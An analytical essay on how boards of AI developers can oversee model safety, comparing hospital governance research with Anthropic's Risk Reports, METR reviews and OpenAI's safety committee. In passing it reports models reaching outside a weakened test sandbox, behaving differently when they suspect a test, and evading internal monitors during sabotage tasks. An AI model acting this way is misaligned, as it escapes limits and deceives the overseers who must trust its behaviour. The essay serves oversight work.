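Red-amber-green ratings are popular because they are easy to read. But the colour depends on where someone set the target, so chance variation alone can turn a rating red. Brown (2019), in *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, studied eight Australian public hospitals, reading a year of board and committee papers at each, interviewing 39 people and sitting in on a quality committee meeting. One quality manager said that a red flag for ordinary variation made senior staff and the board think "oh my god we're not doing well in this".

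The opposite reaction, getting used to a warning, may be more dangerous. Some hospitals set a target of zero for harms they could not entirely prevent, so the indicator was red nearly all the time and directors could come to ignore it. One hospital dealt with this by counting only preventable falls. This is sensible, but it lowers the number without making any patient safer, so a board needs to know when the definition changed and who decides which falls were preventable.

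Brown also found that the main board dashboard was a poor guide to what directors saw. Only three of the eight hospitals gave the number of serious incidents on their main dashboard, but six gave it somewhere in the board's or the quality committee's dashboards. Four hospitals reported falls on the main dashboard, and all eight reported them somewhere in the wider set. Much of the important material went to the committee in separate reports. Outsiders would therefore have underestimated these boards if they had judged them by the main dashboard, and directors would have missed a lot if they had read only that.

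The separate reports varied much more than the dashboards. Six of the eight hospitals were in the state of Victoria, and a state government department sent hospitals the results of a patient experience survey in a standard format. One hospital passed none of the results to its board or committee, and two passed on only one or a few indicators. The other five passed on everything, and four of them added a briefing on the problems and what staff were doing about them. The chief executive of one hospital said "we're just presenting what has historically been presented".

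Even well-run boards seem to find it hard to use data to improve care. Jones and colleagues rated only one of the 15 English organizations they studied high on this. They rated four others high overall but only medium on using data.

### What AI safety reports contain

AI developers produce several kinds of safety report, which cover different things. OpenAI's Capabilities Report covers what a model could do, and its Safeguards Report covers what would stop someone misusing it. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, gives test results and known problems. Anthropic's Risk Report covers the company's models together as of a particular date, including unreleased ones. The August 2026 edition disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A committee would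 not have learned about that model from system cards.

| Report | Main contents | What is known about who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report (OpenAI) | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | The Safety Advisory Group. The board committee can demand reports, but it is unclear whether it gets this one automatically. |
| Safeguards Report (OpenAI) | Routes to severe harm, the safeguard for each, and the remaining risk | As above |
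| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Risks from released and unreleased models, protections, and the case for going ahead | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, normally after management has approved it. The public gets a redacted version. |
| System card (several developers) | Test results for one model or release, sometimes with an outside evaluator's summary | Anyone, after publication. It is unclear whether directors see a draft. |
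| Embedded assessment (Transluce at OpenAI) | An outside assessor's findings on OpenAI's own tests | OpenAI's committee will get the findings without redactions. |

The August Risk Report ran to 186 pages, somewhat longer than the median set of English hospital board papers. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covers three main dangers: models that act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. The company rates each danger in words. Its rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, while its rating for automated research stayed at "low".

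An unchanged rating can hide a loss of confidence in it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic kept the "low" rating for automated research with noticeably less conviction than before. The company's best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. A flat line on a saturated test may only mean that the test can no longer detect improvement, whereas a flat line on a hospital's control chart usually means that care is stable.

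The threshold can change as well. Anthropic's rule on novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Risk Report concludes that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, and Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy. But a dashboard that read "below threshold" both before and after the change would not show directors that the result depended on the new wording.

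The Next Web reported a different gap, in which Anthropic ran conversations involving contractors without the filters that block help with biological weapons. ai.rud.is appears to describe the same problem. It says the filters had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier, and that the gap led Anthropic to revise a previous risk assessment. Tests of how well the filters worked could not have revealed this, because even a filter that blocks nearly every attack in testing cannot block attacks in conversations that never pass through it. A report to directors therefore needs one figure for how well a safeguard works and another for how much of the model's use it covers.

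Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report, but did not expect the company to make them all public.

Outside evaluations in a system card are summaries too. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, though METR signed off on the final version.

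The evidence can also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the system card included observations that METR (2026) had made on 23 September, using an early version of the model. Four days before the release, METR had published a much better-informed assessment of Anthropic's research, and it refers readers to that assessment in its summary. A director who received the system card without knowing about the later assessment might have mistaken a seven-week-old opinion for METR's latest.

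### What no failures in 300 trials means

Suppose staff attack a new model's safeguards 300 times and the safeguards hold every time. A dashboard would probably show "100% blocked" in green.

If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. More generally, *n* trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/*n*.

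Suppose a model's safeguards fail in 1% of trials and people use the model a million times a day. If every use were as dangerous as a trial, the safeguards would fail 10,000 times a day. But most people are asking for help with an email or some code. If only one use in 10,000 is a serious attempt to get round the safeguards, there would be 100 attempts a day and about one would succeed. That is still terrible for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Staff would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

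These calculations also understate the risk, because they rest on the assumption that real attackers are like the testers. Attackers can try again after each refusal and share whatever works. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More of the same tests won't help much if nobody has tried the method that an attacker eventually uses.

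Three hundred trials are still good evidence that the safeguards fail less than a tenth of the time, which may be all a committee needs to know when the harm is minor. But directors can't tell whether there were enough trials for the harm in question unless the report gives the number of trials next to the percentage.

### Which differences a director could rely on

Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a model during testing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports how often three models did so. The precision of these rates depends on the number of scenarios, so the last two columns show the likely range of the true rate for two hypothetical test sizes.

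| Model | Share of scenarios in which it went outside | Likely range with 100 scenarios | Likely range with 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 1% to 9% | 2.2% to 4.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 1% to 9% | 2.4% to 4.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 30% to 49% | 36% to 42% |

A director could rely on the drop from Mythos 5 to either newer model, because the ranges are far apart even with 100 scenarios. But Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only two scenarios when each is tested on 1,000, so a dashboard arrow for "improved since Opus 5.5" would be showing noise. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish a gap this small from chance.

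The ranges assume that the scenarios are independent. If staff wrote 20 basic situations and produced 50 variations of each, a model that mishandles one variation may mishandle the other 49, and the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

The figures are also weaker evidence if a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Running more scenarios does not fix this problem. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

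### What METR found in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a good example of what an outside reader can add, because the dispute was about one sentence. The company's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI's work is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

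Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

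METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold, and thought the report had understated the pace.

The public sentence was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The threshold turned an uncertain estimate into a yes or no, which matters because under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold can make an outside review of the report compulsory.

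Anthropic's directors may well have known more than the public, because the policy sends them the Risk Report. A director who read the private version could have found the caveat, but one who relied on a summary that read "below threshold" would have missed it.

METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. That reason does not apply to Anthropic's board, which should be able to read all of the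 evidence.

METR's result lost detail when others summarized it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced it as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a news story, but a director deciding how to respond would also want to know that METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks, and what its range was.

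On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in its amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The statement cannot be attributed entirely to METR's review, because Anthropic had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold.

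How much an outside reader can add depends on their access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who also work at METR, had only the internal version of the report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but did neither.

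Reading a report's argument without the underlying data can still be worthwhile. Months earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. That possibility was central to the November dispute. Any director could have asked about it from the argument alone, but it took a specialist to notice that it was missing.

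### What a usable board report would contain

A committee needs enough detail beside each headline figure to judge how far to trust it, but it doesn't need every test result. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Typical dashboard entry | Entry a director could use |
|---|---|
| Attacks blocked: 100% (green) | No successes in 300 attacks, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. Three experts worked on this for two weeks. |
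| Filters: active (green) | Filters cover 96% of conversations. The rest come from internal and contractor accounts, and staff will add filters there by 1 March. |
| Out-of-bounds actions: 3.1%, improved | 31 of 1,000 scenarios, against 33 for the last model, so no reliable change. The model voiced suspicion of a test in 200 of them. |
| Research speed-up: below threshold | Best estimate 1.9 times, likely range 1.3 to 3. The threshold is 2, so we can't say whether we have crossed it. |
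| Weapons capability: below threshold | Below the threshold we adopted in July. The model would have exceeded the previous one. |

The entries on the right would fit on one page, and the test records, full safeguards analysis and any outside review could follow it. Brown found a similar arrangement at hospitals with more mature reporting, where a summary table came with longer trends, an explanation of the figures and the action staff had taken. Some of those hospitals let staff enter "no action required", which is useful because staff would otherwise have to produce a plan for every small fluctuation in the figures.

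The page should also give the date of the evidence, the exact model version that staff tested, and any change to a test or definition since the last report. If someone on the safety staff disagrees with a conclusion, the page should include the objection next to it, in that person's own words.

Control charts would suit only some of the data a committee sees. Schmidtke and colleagues note that analysts usually want between 10 and 35 data points before they draw a chart's lines. A developer can collect that many within months by counting safeguard failures or unauthorized actions each week for a model in use. It will rarely have that many comparable results across releases, because the models and the tests both change. For results across releases, a range beside each figure is less misleading than a trend line. The developer should report a single serious event, such as a model escaping from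 its test environment, to the committee at once, without waiting for the next chart.

The committee should choose the summary report's format itself and require management to explain any change. Duckett describes a government-commissioned review in Victoria that designed a standard report for hospital boards, with control charts for the main indicators and about 70 additional indicators. Seventy indicators are too many for a front page, but a standard report makes it harder for a hospital to drop an indicator that has started to look bad.

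Directors should also agree in advance what result would make them delay a release or ask for more tests. They can use statistics to work out how often a given limit will cause a false alarm and how often it will miss a real problem, but they have to judge which mistake is worse. A hospital board might reasonably wait for 11 falls before it investigates a ward. For a model that may help someone make a biological weapon, a committee should accept many more false alarms, even though each one may delay the company by a week.

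## Meeting time, staff and the pace of releases

Directors need time to question even a good report. The members of OpenAI's board safety committee serve part-time, and the company released or updated about ten models and products in nine weeks in the autumn of 2026. Hospital researchers have studied how much time boards spend on safety, but others have drawn stronger advice from their results than the results justify.

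### What hospital surveys found about time

Three American surveys collected data on the share of hospital board meeting time spent on quality of care. The results appeared in *Engagement of leadership in quality improvement initiatives* (Vaughn, Koepke and colleagues, 2006), *Board engagement in quality* (Jiang, Lockee and colleagues, 2008) and Jha and Epstein (2010). The table combines these results with details from the review by Parand and colleagues.

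| Survey | Who answered | Threshold | Boards above it | Outcome measured | Link with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaughn and colleagues | Executives at 413 hospitals | More than 25% of board time | 28% | Index of risk-adjusted deaths, illness and complications | Better scores above the threshold |
| Jha and Epstein | 722 board chairs | At least 20% | 42% | 19 recommended practices for three conditions | High-performing hospitals were more likely to be above it |
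| Jiang and colleagues | 562 hospital and system leaders | More than 20% | 41% | Deaths from six conditions | None reported |

Jiang's team found lower mortality at hospitals whose boards had a quality committee. The other two surveys support a link with meeting time, but neither shows a threshold at 20% or 25%, which are the points where the researchers chose to divide the answers.

The higher figure soon became advice to hospital boards. In *Getting Boards on Board*, Conway (2008) described a national campaign that asked every hospital board to spend more than 25% of its meeting time on quality and safety. He cited Vaughn's research in support, and 1,667 organizations had signed up.

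The people surveyed may not have known the true share. In a smaller study of 30 hospitals that Parand and colleagues reviewed, chief executives put the share of board meetings devoted to quality at 35%, and board chairs at 27%. That gap is wider than the one between the two thresholds. The surveys also counted only time in meetings, and a board can easily spend an hour on quality without learning anything.

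The more serious objection is again confounding, since good managers could produce both more board time and better care. Tsai and colleagues found that hospitals whose boards scored above the median had an average management score of 2.98, against 2.70 for the rest, according to Relias Media. Some of the apparent effect of board time is therefore probably due to good managers.

English hospital boards spend a larger share of their time on quality than American boards do. But Jha et al., who heard from 132 of 171 English board chairs, found that the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's performance was generally weaker than in the United States. Brown summarized the research in 2019 and described the links between board engagement and quality as generally small. A board that never discusses safety can hardly oversee it, but no study has shown that raising the share of board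 time spent on quality from 15% to 25% saves patients.

The percentages don't apply to AI developers, since a safety committee spends nearly all of its time on safety. A hospital board that meets for 18 hours a year and follows Conway's advice spends at least four and a half hours on quality. An AI safety committee that meets for the same time can spend nearly all 18 hours on safety, but it also has to deal with individual releases, so hours per release is a more useful measure.

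### OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026

The dates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its *Safety* news page and the list of system cards in its *Deployment safety*.

| Date in 2026 | Release or update |
|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | Dots, "always-on agents" that run on Astra |
| 7 October | Update to Sol and Luna |
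| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | Second update to Luna |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber |

Three more system cards, for GPT-Live-1.1, GPT-Rosalind-6 and ChatGPT Images 2.6, have no date on the list but apparently fall between 7 October and 5 November. OpenAI also lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models without a date. The GPT-6.2 generation followed, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis published results for GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

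Without GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2, that makes ten releases or updates in nine weeks, or nearly 60 a year. That rate is probably somewhat inflated, because new generations of models tend to come with a cluster of variants. A safety committee could also reasonably skip reviewing an image generator. Counting only Astra, Terra, Cyber and the first release of Sol and Luna gives four in nine weeks, or about 23 a year.

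### A time budget for the committee

OpenAI has not made public how often its committee meets or how many days before a launch the committee receives the evidence, so the budget below rests on assumptions.

If the committee holds six three-hour meetings a year and the company makes twelve releases, the committee has 18 hours, or 90 minutes for each release. If management presents for half of that time and five directors share the rest, each director has nine minutes for questions and answers. The committee also has to cover incidents, changes to the safety framework and letters from worried employees in the same 18 hours.

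If a committee holds *M* meetings of *H* hours each, spends a share *s* of that time on other business and has *R* releases to review, it has 60 × *M* × *H* × (1 − *s*) / *R* minutes for each release.

| Meetings a year | Length | Other business | Releases a year | Minutes per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 hours | None | 12 | 90 |
| 6 | 3 hours | One third | 12 | 60 |
| 6 | 3 hours | One third | 24 | 30 |
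| 6 | 3 hours | One third | 60 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 hours | One third | 12 | 27 |
| 12 | 3 hours | One third | 24 | 60 |
| 12 | 6 hours | One third | 12 | 240 |

Twelve releases a year looks low for OpenAI, so the third row probably fits it better than the first. Conway recommended that a hospital's chief executive personally investigate one serious patient injury and present it to the board in a session of at least an hour. A committee in the third row would spend half that time on a frontier model.

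Directors can also read before they meet. The Astra system card, with the appendices OpenAI added during September, is about 247,000 characters long, or roughly 41,000 words. It takes almost three hours to read at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for easier material. Twelve documents of that length would take about 34 hours, nearly twice the assumed meeting time. Many releases get only a short addendum, which reduces the reading, but a director who wanted to examine the test records behind the card would need far longer.

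Reading the card early also has a drawback, because the text may still change. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment to explain more fully what its tests could not establish. Thirteen days after that, it corrected scores on a health test that staff had configured wrongly. These changes suggest that the people writing the card were also short of time, though not that the release was a mistake.

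The timing of meetings may limit a committee more than the total number of hours. Six evenly spaced meetings a year are about 61 days apart, so a committee on that schedule would have had only about a 44% chance of meeting in the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. With monthly meetings, the chance would be about 89%. A committee can call a special meeting, and presumably would for Astra. But directors with full-time jobs can't always clear half a day at short notice, and whoever decides that a special meeting is necessary has considerable influence over what the committee reviews.

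The pace could increase further. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) says that once AI can fully automate AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so. Christiano was extremely uncertain about when that might happen, and gave a range of several months to several years. On the assumed schedule, the committee he has just joined would meet three times in those six months.

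### Why staff can stand in for directors' hours

A committee can get more hours by hiring staff. One full-time analyst works about 1,800 hours a year, a hundred times the assumed meeting time. With twelve releases a year, that is 150 hours for each.

Most of the work before a decision doesn't require a director. An analyst could compare management's briefing with the original test results, request any that are missing, talk to the engineers and list the two or three points on which people disagree. The directors could then spend their 90 minutes on those points. The highly rated English hospital boards used their quality committees in much the same way.

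Staff can't vote in the directors' place, and they add another filter between the evidence and the directors. If an analyst misses a problem, the committee may be too confident. But an analyst the committee hires, pays and can dismiss has much less reason than a product manager to leave out bad news. Outside assessors can do some of this work, though the current ones at OpenAI have their own questions to answer and will be there for only a few months.

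The committee once had more technical members. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, it included the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the company promised to consult outside experts. Those employees knew the models well but, like Altman, were helping to review their own work. Making the committee independent ended that conflict of interest but also removed members who worked on the models full time.

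In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. The restructuring agreements require the company to give the foundation the resources and personnel it reasonably needs for its mission, so the committee has a strong basis for requesting them. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish specific figures for the committee's funding, personnel and access to the company's technology, so outsiders can track them over time.

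Despite the lack of public evidence of staff, the committee may have its own analysts, or it may borrow lawyers and researchers from the company. Borrowed staff would give the committee more working hours, but they would still answer to management.

The main public change since then is Christiano's appointment to the committee on 9 September. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so he can probably read a technical report faster than most directors. But the OpenAI Foundation described him as a senior adviser at a government AI center, so he too has another job. Neither the foundation's announcement nor his own statement mentions staff for the committee, and one expert can't do the work of a team when several releases arrive in the same month.

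### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A committee without its own staff depends on how the company organizes its safety teams. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026).

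The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

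In both accounts, senior people in separate teams take responsibility for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mostly on whether a preparedness team still exists when its work is divided this way. Outsiders can't settle that without knowing who still works together and who writes the overall assessment.

The second question matters more to the committee than the team's name. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. If that is right, the committee may get a cyber assessment from one group and a self-improvement assessment from another, and have to work out for itself what a model that is strong in both could do. The directors don't have time for that. If Jain's office combines the assessments, little may have changed for the directors. There is also a reasonable case for the new structure, because a biologist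 who works beside the people training a model may notice problems sooner than a separate team would.

In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would take over as head of safety. Someone who oversees both can settle disputes between them quickly. The committee might then hear only the outcome, unless it has someone with the time to find out what the dispute was about.

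### Reviewing only the exceptions

One reply is that a committee shouldn't review every release. It could approve thresholds and required safeguards in advance, let management release any model that meets them, and spend its time on the rest. If a third of the 18 hours goes to other business and only three of the twelve releases need its review, the committee has four hours for each of those three, instead of one hour for each of the twelve.

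This is probably the only workable approach at OpenAI's current pace. Directors who insisted on discussing every update to Luna would have less time for the next Astra. But the committee would depend heavily on the rules that define an exception, and several kinds of problem can fall outside those rules.

The rules may be unfinished when a case arrives, as OpenAI's were when Astra reached the Critical threshold. The committee then has to write the standard and judge the model against it in the same few weeks, which advance rules were supposed to prevent.

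A new model can be worse than the last in ways that cross none of OpenAI's thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. According to the system card, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than its predecessor overall. Astra would have reached the committee as an exception anyway because of its cyber rating, but a weaker model with the same drop in monitorability might have counted as routine.

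A product can also change the risk without changing the model. A rare failure has many more chances to occur in an agent that runs all day than in one that stops after a single task. OpenAI described dots as built on existing capabilities, and covered them in an appendix to the Astra card. A rule based only on what a model can do would miss the added risk.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a committee reviews any update that raises a model's score on a dangerous task by more than five points. Six updates of three points each would raise the score by 18 points without a review. The committee can avoid this by comparing every update with the last version it reviewed, but someone has to keep track of which version that was.

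Finally, management usually decides whether a release is an exception, and it may be wrong in good faith, as OpenAI was when it expected little from ChatGPT. A committee can check these decisions by reviewing a few randomly chosen routine releases. Conway similarly recommended that hospital boards commission a review of 20 randomly chosen patient charts for signs of harm. If a committee added two of the nine routine releases to its three exceptions, it would still have nearly two and a half hours for each. If one of the nine had a serious problem, the committee would have only a 22% chance of picking it, so the main benefit would be that staff had to prepare every routine release as though a director might ask about it.

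Exceptions also need a minimum notice period, because they tend to arise when everyone is in a hurry. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating two days before the release. The committee may have had the evidence well before then, but if it received the final version only on the day of the announcement, a 14-day rule would have moved the launch from 3 to 15 September. A staged release could make the delay less disruptive. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". If OpenAI put the 14 days between those two stages, the first customers would not have to wait, and the committee could review how the model behaved in real use before most people had access.

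## Expertise and independence of committee members

Even with a good report and enough time, directors must be able to tell a strong test from a weak one and be willing to object, perhaps to people they serve with on another board. English hospitals with more doctors on their boards tended to earn better quality ratings. OpenAI's board safety committee has at least two members who can judge AI research, but most of its members probably also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

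### Doctors on English hospital boards

Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), in *Clinicians on the board*, used the websites and annual reports of English hospital trusts to identify directors trained as doctors, nurses or other clinicians. They compared this information with the regulator's rating of each trust's quality of care, from 1 (weak) to 4 (excellent). Their data contain 240 observations from 2006 to 2009, each covering one trust in one year. On average, doctors held about 14% of board seats.

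Trusts with more doctors on the board tended to have better ratings, after adjusting for size, teaching status, patients' average age and other factors. Where doctors held 8.3% of the seats (one on a board of 12), the predicted chance of the top rating was 22.8% and the chance of one of the two lowest ratings was 23%. Where they held 18.2% (two on a board of 11), the chances were 30.2% and 17%. The law required a medical director and a nursing director on each board, so the study is mostly about what a second doctor adds.

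The ratings had no significant link with the presence of nurses and other clinicians, or with having a doctor as chief executive. Veronesi and colleagues suggest that a larger group of clinicians contributing together matters more than a single prominent leader.

They also tried to rule out the possibility that successful hospitals simply attract doctors to their boards. The link remained when they used the board's makeup from the year before the rating, and when they estimated the number of doctors from the chief executive's background and the population each trust served. The second test works only if neither factor affects care in any other way, and both plausibly could.

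The result for deaths is too large to take at face value. The paper's figures imply that having two doctors rather than one is associated with a death rate about six points lower, on a scale where 100 is the expected rate. As with board quality committees, good management probably explains some of that gap.

Other research mostly finds a link in the same direction. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, a 2016 review, reports that all but one of its studies linked clinicians in leadership to better care. *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, a 2024 review, is slightly more mixed. It includes one study that found no difference in death rates or patients' experience, and another that found better care but weaker finances in hospitals with medical leaders. Two of its favorable results come from Veronesi's team, so the review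 is only partly independent of that team's work.

Most of the clinicians in Veronesi's data were executives who ran part of the hospital. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be giving a board seat to the head of safety rather than to an outside professor. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in 2024, when it removed its own employees from the committee. The hospital results support having technical knowledge on a board, but they don't show that an outside expert provides it as well as an insider.

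### One expert, or a whole board that can ask questions

Directors are poor judges of their own expertise. *The role of boards in clinical governance* (Bismark, Walter and Studdert, 2013) reports the 2012 survey in Victoria that Duckett described. The survey went to four directors at each of the state's 85 public health services, and 233 of 332 replied. Of these, 208 said their board had moderate or very significant expertise in quality of care. But 46% were not familiar with the national standard on telling patients when something goes wrong, and 37% were not familiar with the national charter of patients' rights. Members of the boards' quality committees knew these two documents no better than other directors.

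Of the 231 directors asked to compare their service's care with that of a typical service in the state, 225 rated it as good or better, six did not know, and none rated it worse. Half of the boards did not compare their results with outside benchmarks, which probably explains some of the optimism. Directors of AI companies have even fewer outside benchmarks, so they could easily overrate their own companies too.

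About nine in ten directors also said more training would be useful, which is hard to reconcile with their high opinion of their boards. One possible explanation is that a director might consider a board to be expert because two of its members are doctors, even if the director cannot follow those doctors' arguments.

*Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* studied six English hospital trusts, drawing on at least 12 interviews and one observed public board meeting at each. One chief nurse described her role as "pricking the conscience of the board continuously". Messages about quality and safety carried more weight where two clinicians on the board, the medical director and the chief nurse, actively supported each other. Directors also listened carefully when an executive spoke outside their own field, such as a finance director commenting on a patient's story.

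The researchers saw strong nurse leadership at four of the six trusts but little challenge or cross-questioning at three of the board meetings, so at least one trust must have had both a strong chief nurse and a board that asked few hard questions. One meeting per trust is a small sample, and directors may have been tougher in private.

An expert's correct objection to a release can fail if too few of the other directors understand and accept it. Suppose a committee of five decides by majority, and an expert member correctly objects to a release. The expert needs two more votes. If each of the other four has a 30% chance of understanding and accepting the argument, independently of the rest, the expert has a 35% chance of getting those votes.

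| Experts who object | Chance that each other member is persuaded | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 35% |
| Two | 30% | 66% |
| One | 50% | 69% |
| Two | 50% | 88% |

In this example, making the other directors somewhat better at following the argument helps about as much as adding a second expert. Real directors influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative. If the other directors deferred to the expert, the expert would win more often even when wrong, so the aim should be to make them better at judging arguments rather than more trusting.

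Expertise can also narrow a board's view. Veronesi and colleagues cite a study of five cancer networks in which some doctors on the boards mainly promoted their own specialty. An alignment researcher on an AI committee might similarly spend too much of the committee's time on deception by models and too little on server security.

### Who sits on OpenAI's committee

The independent committee that OpenAI announced in September 2024 had four members: Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All four were still directors of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the committee, and the foundation announced no departures at the time. The committee therefore probably has five members, though the foundation named only Kolter and Christiano in its announcement.

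Kolter, the chair, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has studied AI since the early 2000s, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, told O'Brien that Kolter had the right sort of background. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

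Christiano's background is closer to the committee's daily work. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

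In his published reasons for joining, Christiano says he thinks AI could soon speed up AI research enough to produce systems far more capable than people. He also thinks that training agents to earn as much reward as possible may teach them to undermine human control and hide that they are doing so. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called these figures subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

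Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He said his appointment neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's practices in particular, and that the world should judge developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

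Of the other three members, Nakasone is a retired general who led US Cyber Command, and that experience is directly relevant to cyberattacks and to protecting models from theft. D'Angelo runs the technology company Quora, and Seligman is a former general counsel of Sony. None of the five is known as a biologist, so the committee will need someone else to help it judge whether laboratory evidence about biological weapons is convincing.

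### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic's technical knowledge is concentrated in management. Chief executive Dario Amodei is a former AI researcher, but he is one of the two people who approve the company's Risk Reports. The directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust include Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent and was appointed in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who was appointed in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither specializes in AI safety.

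The trustees have a wider range of backgrounds. Kahn lists four as of October 2026:

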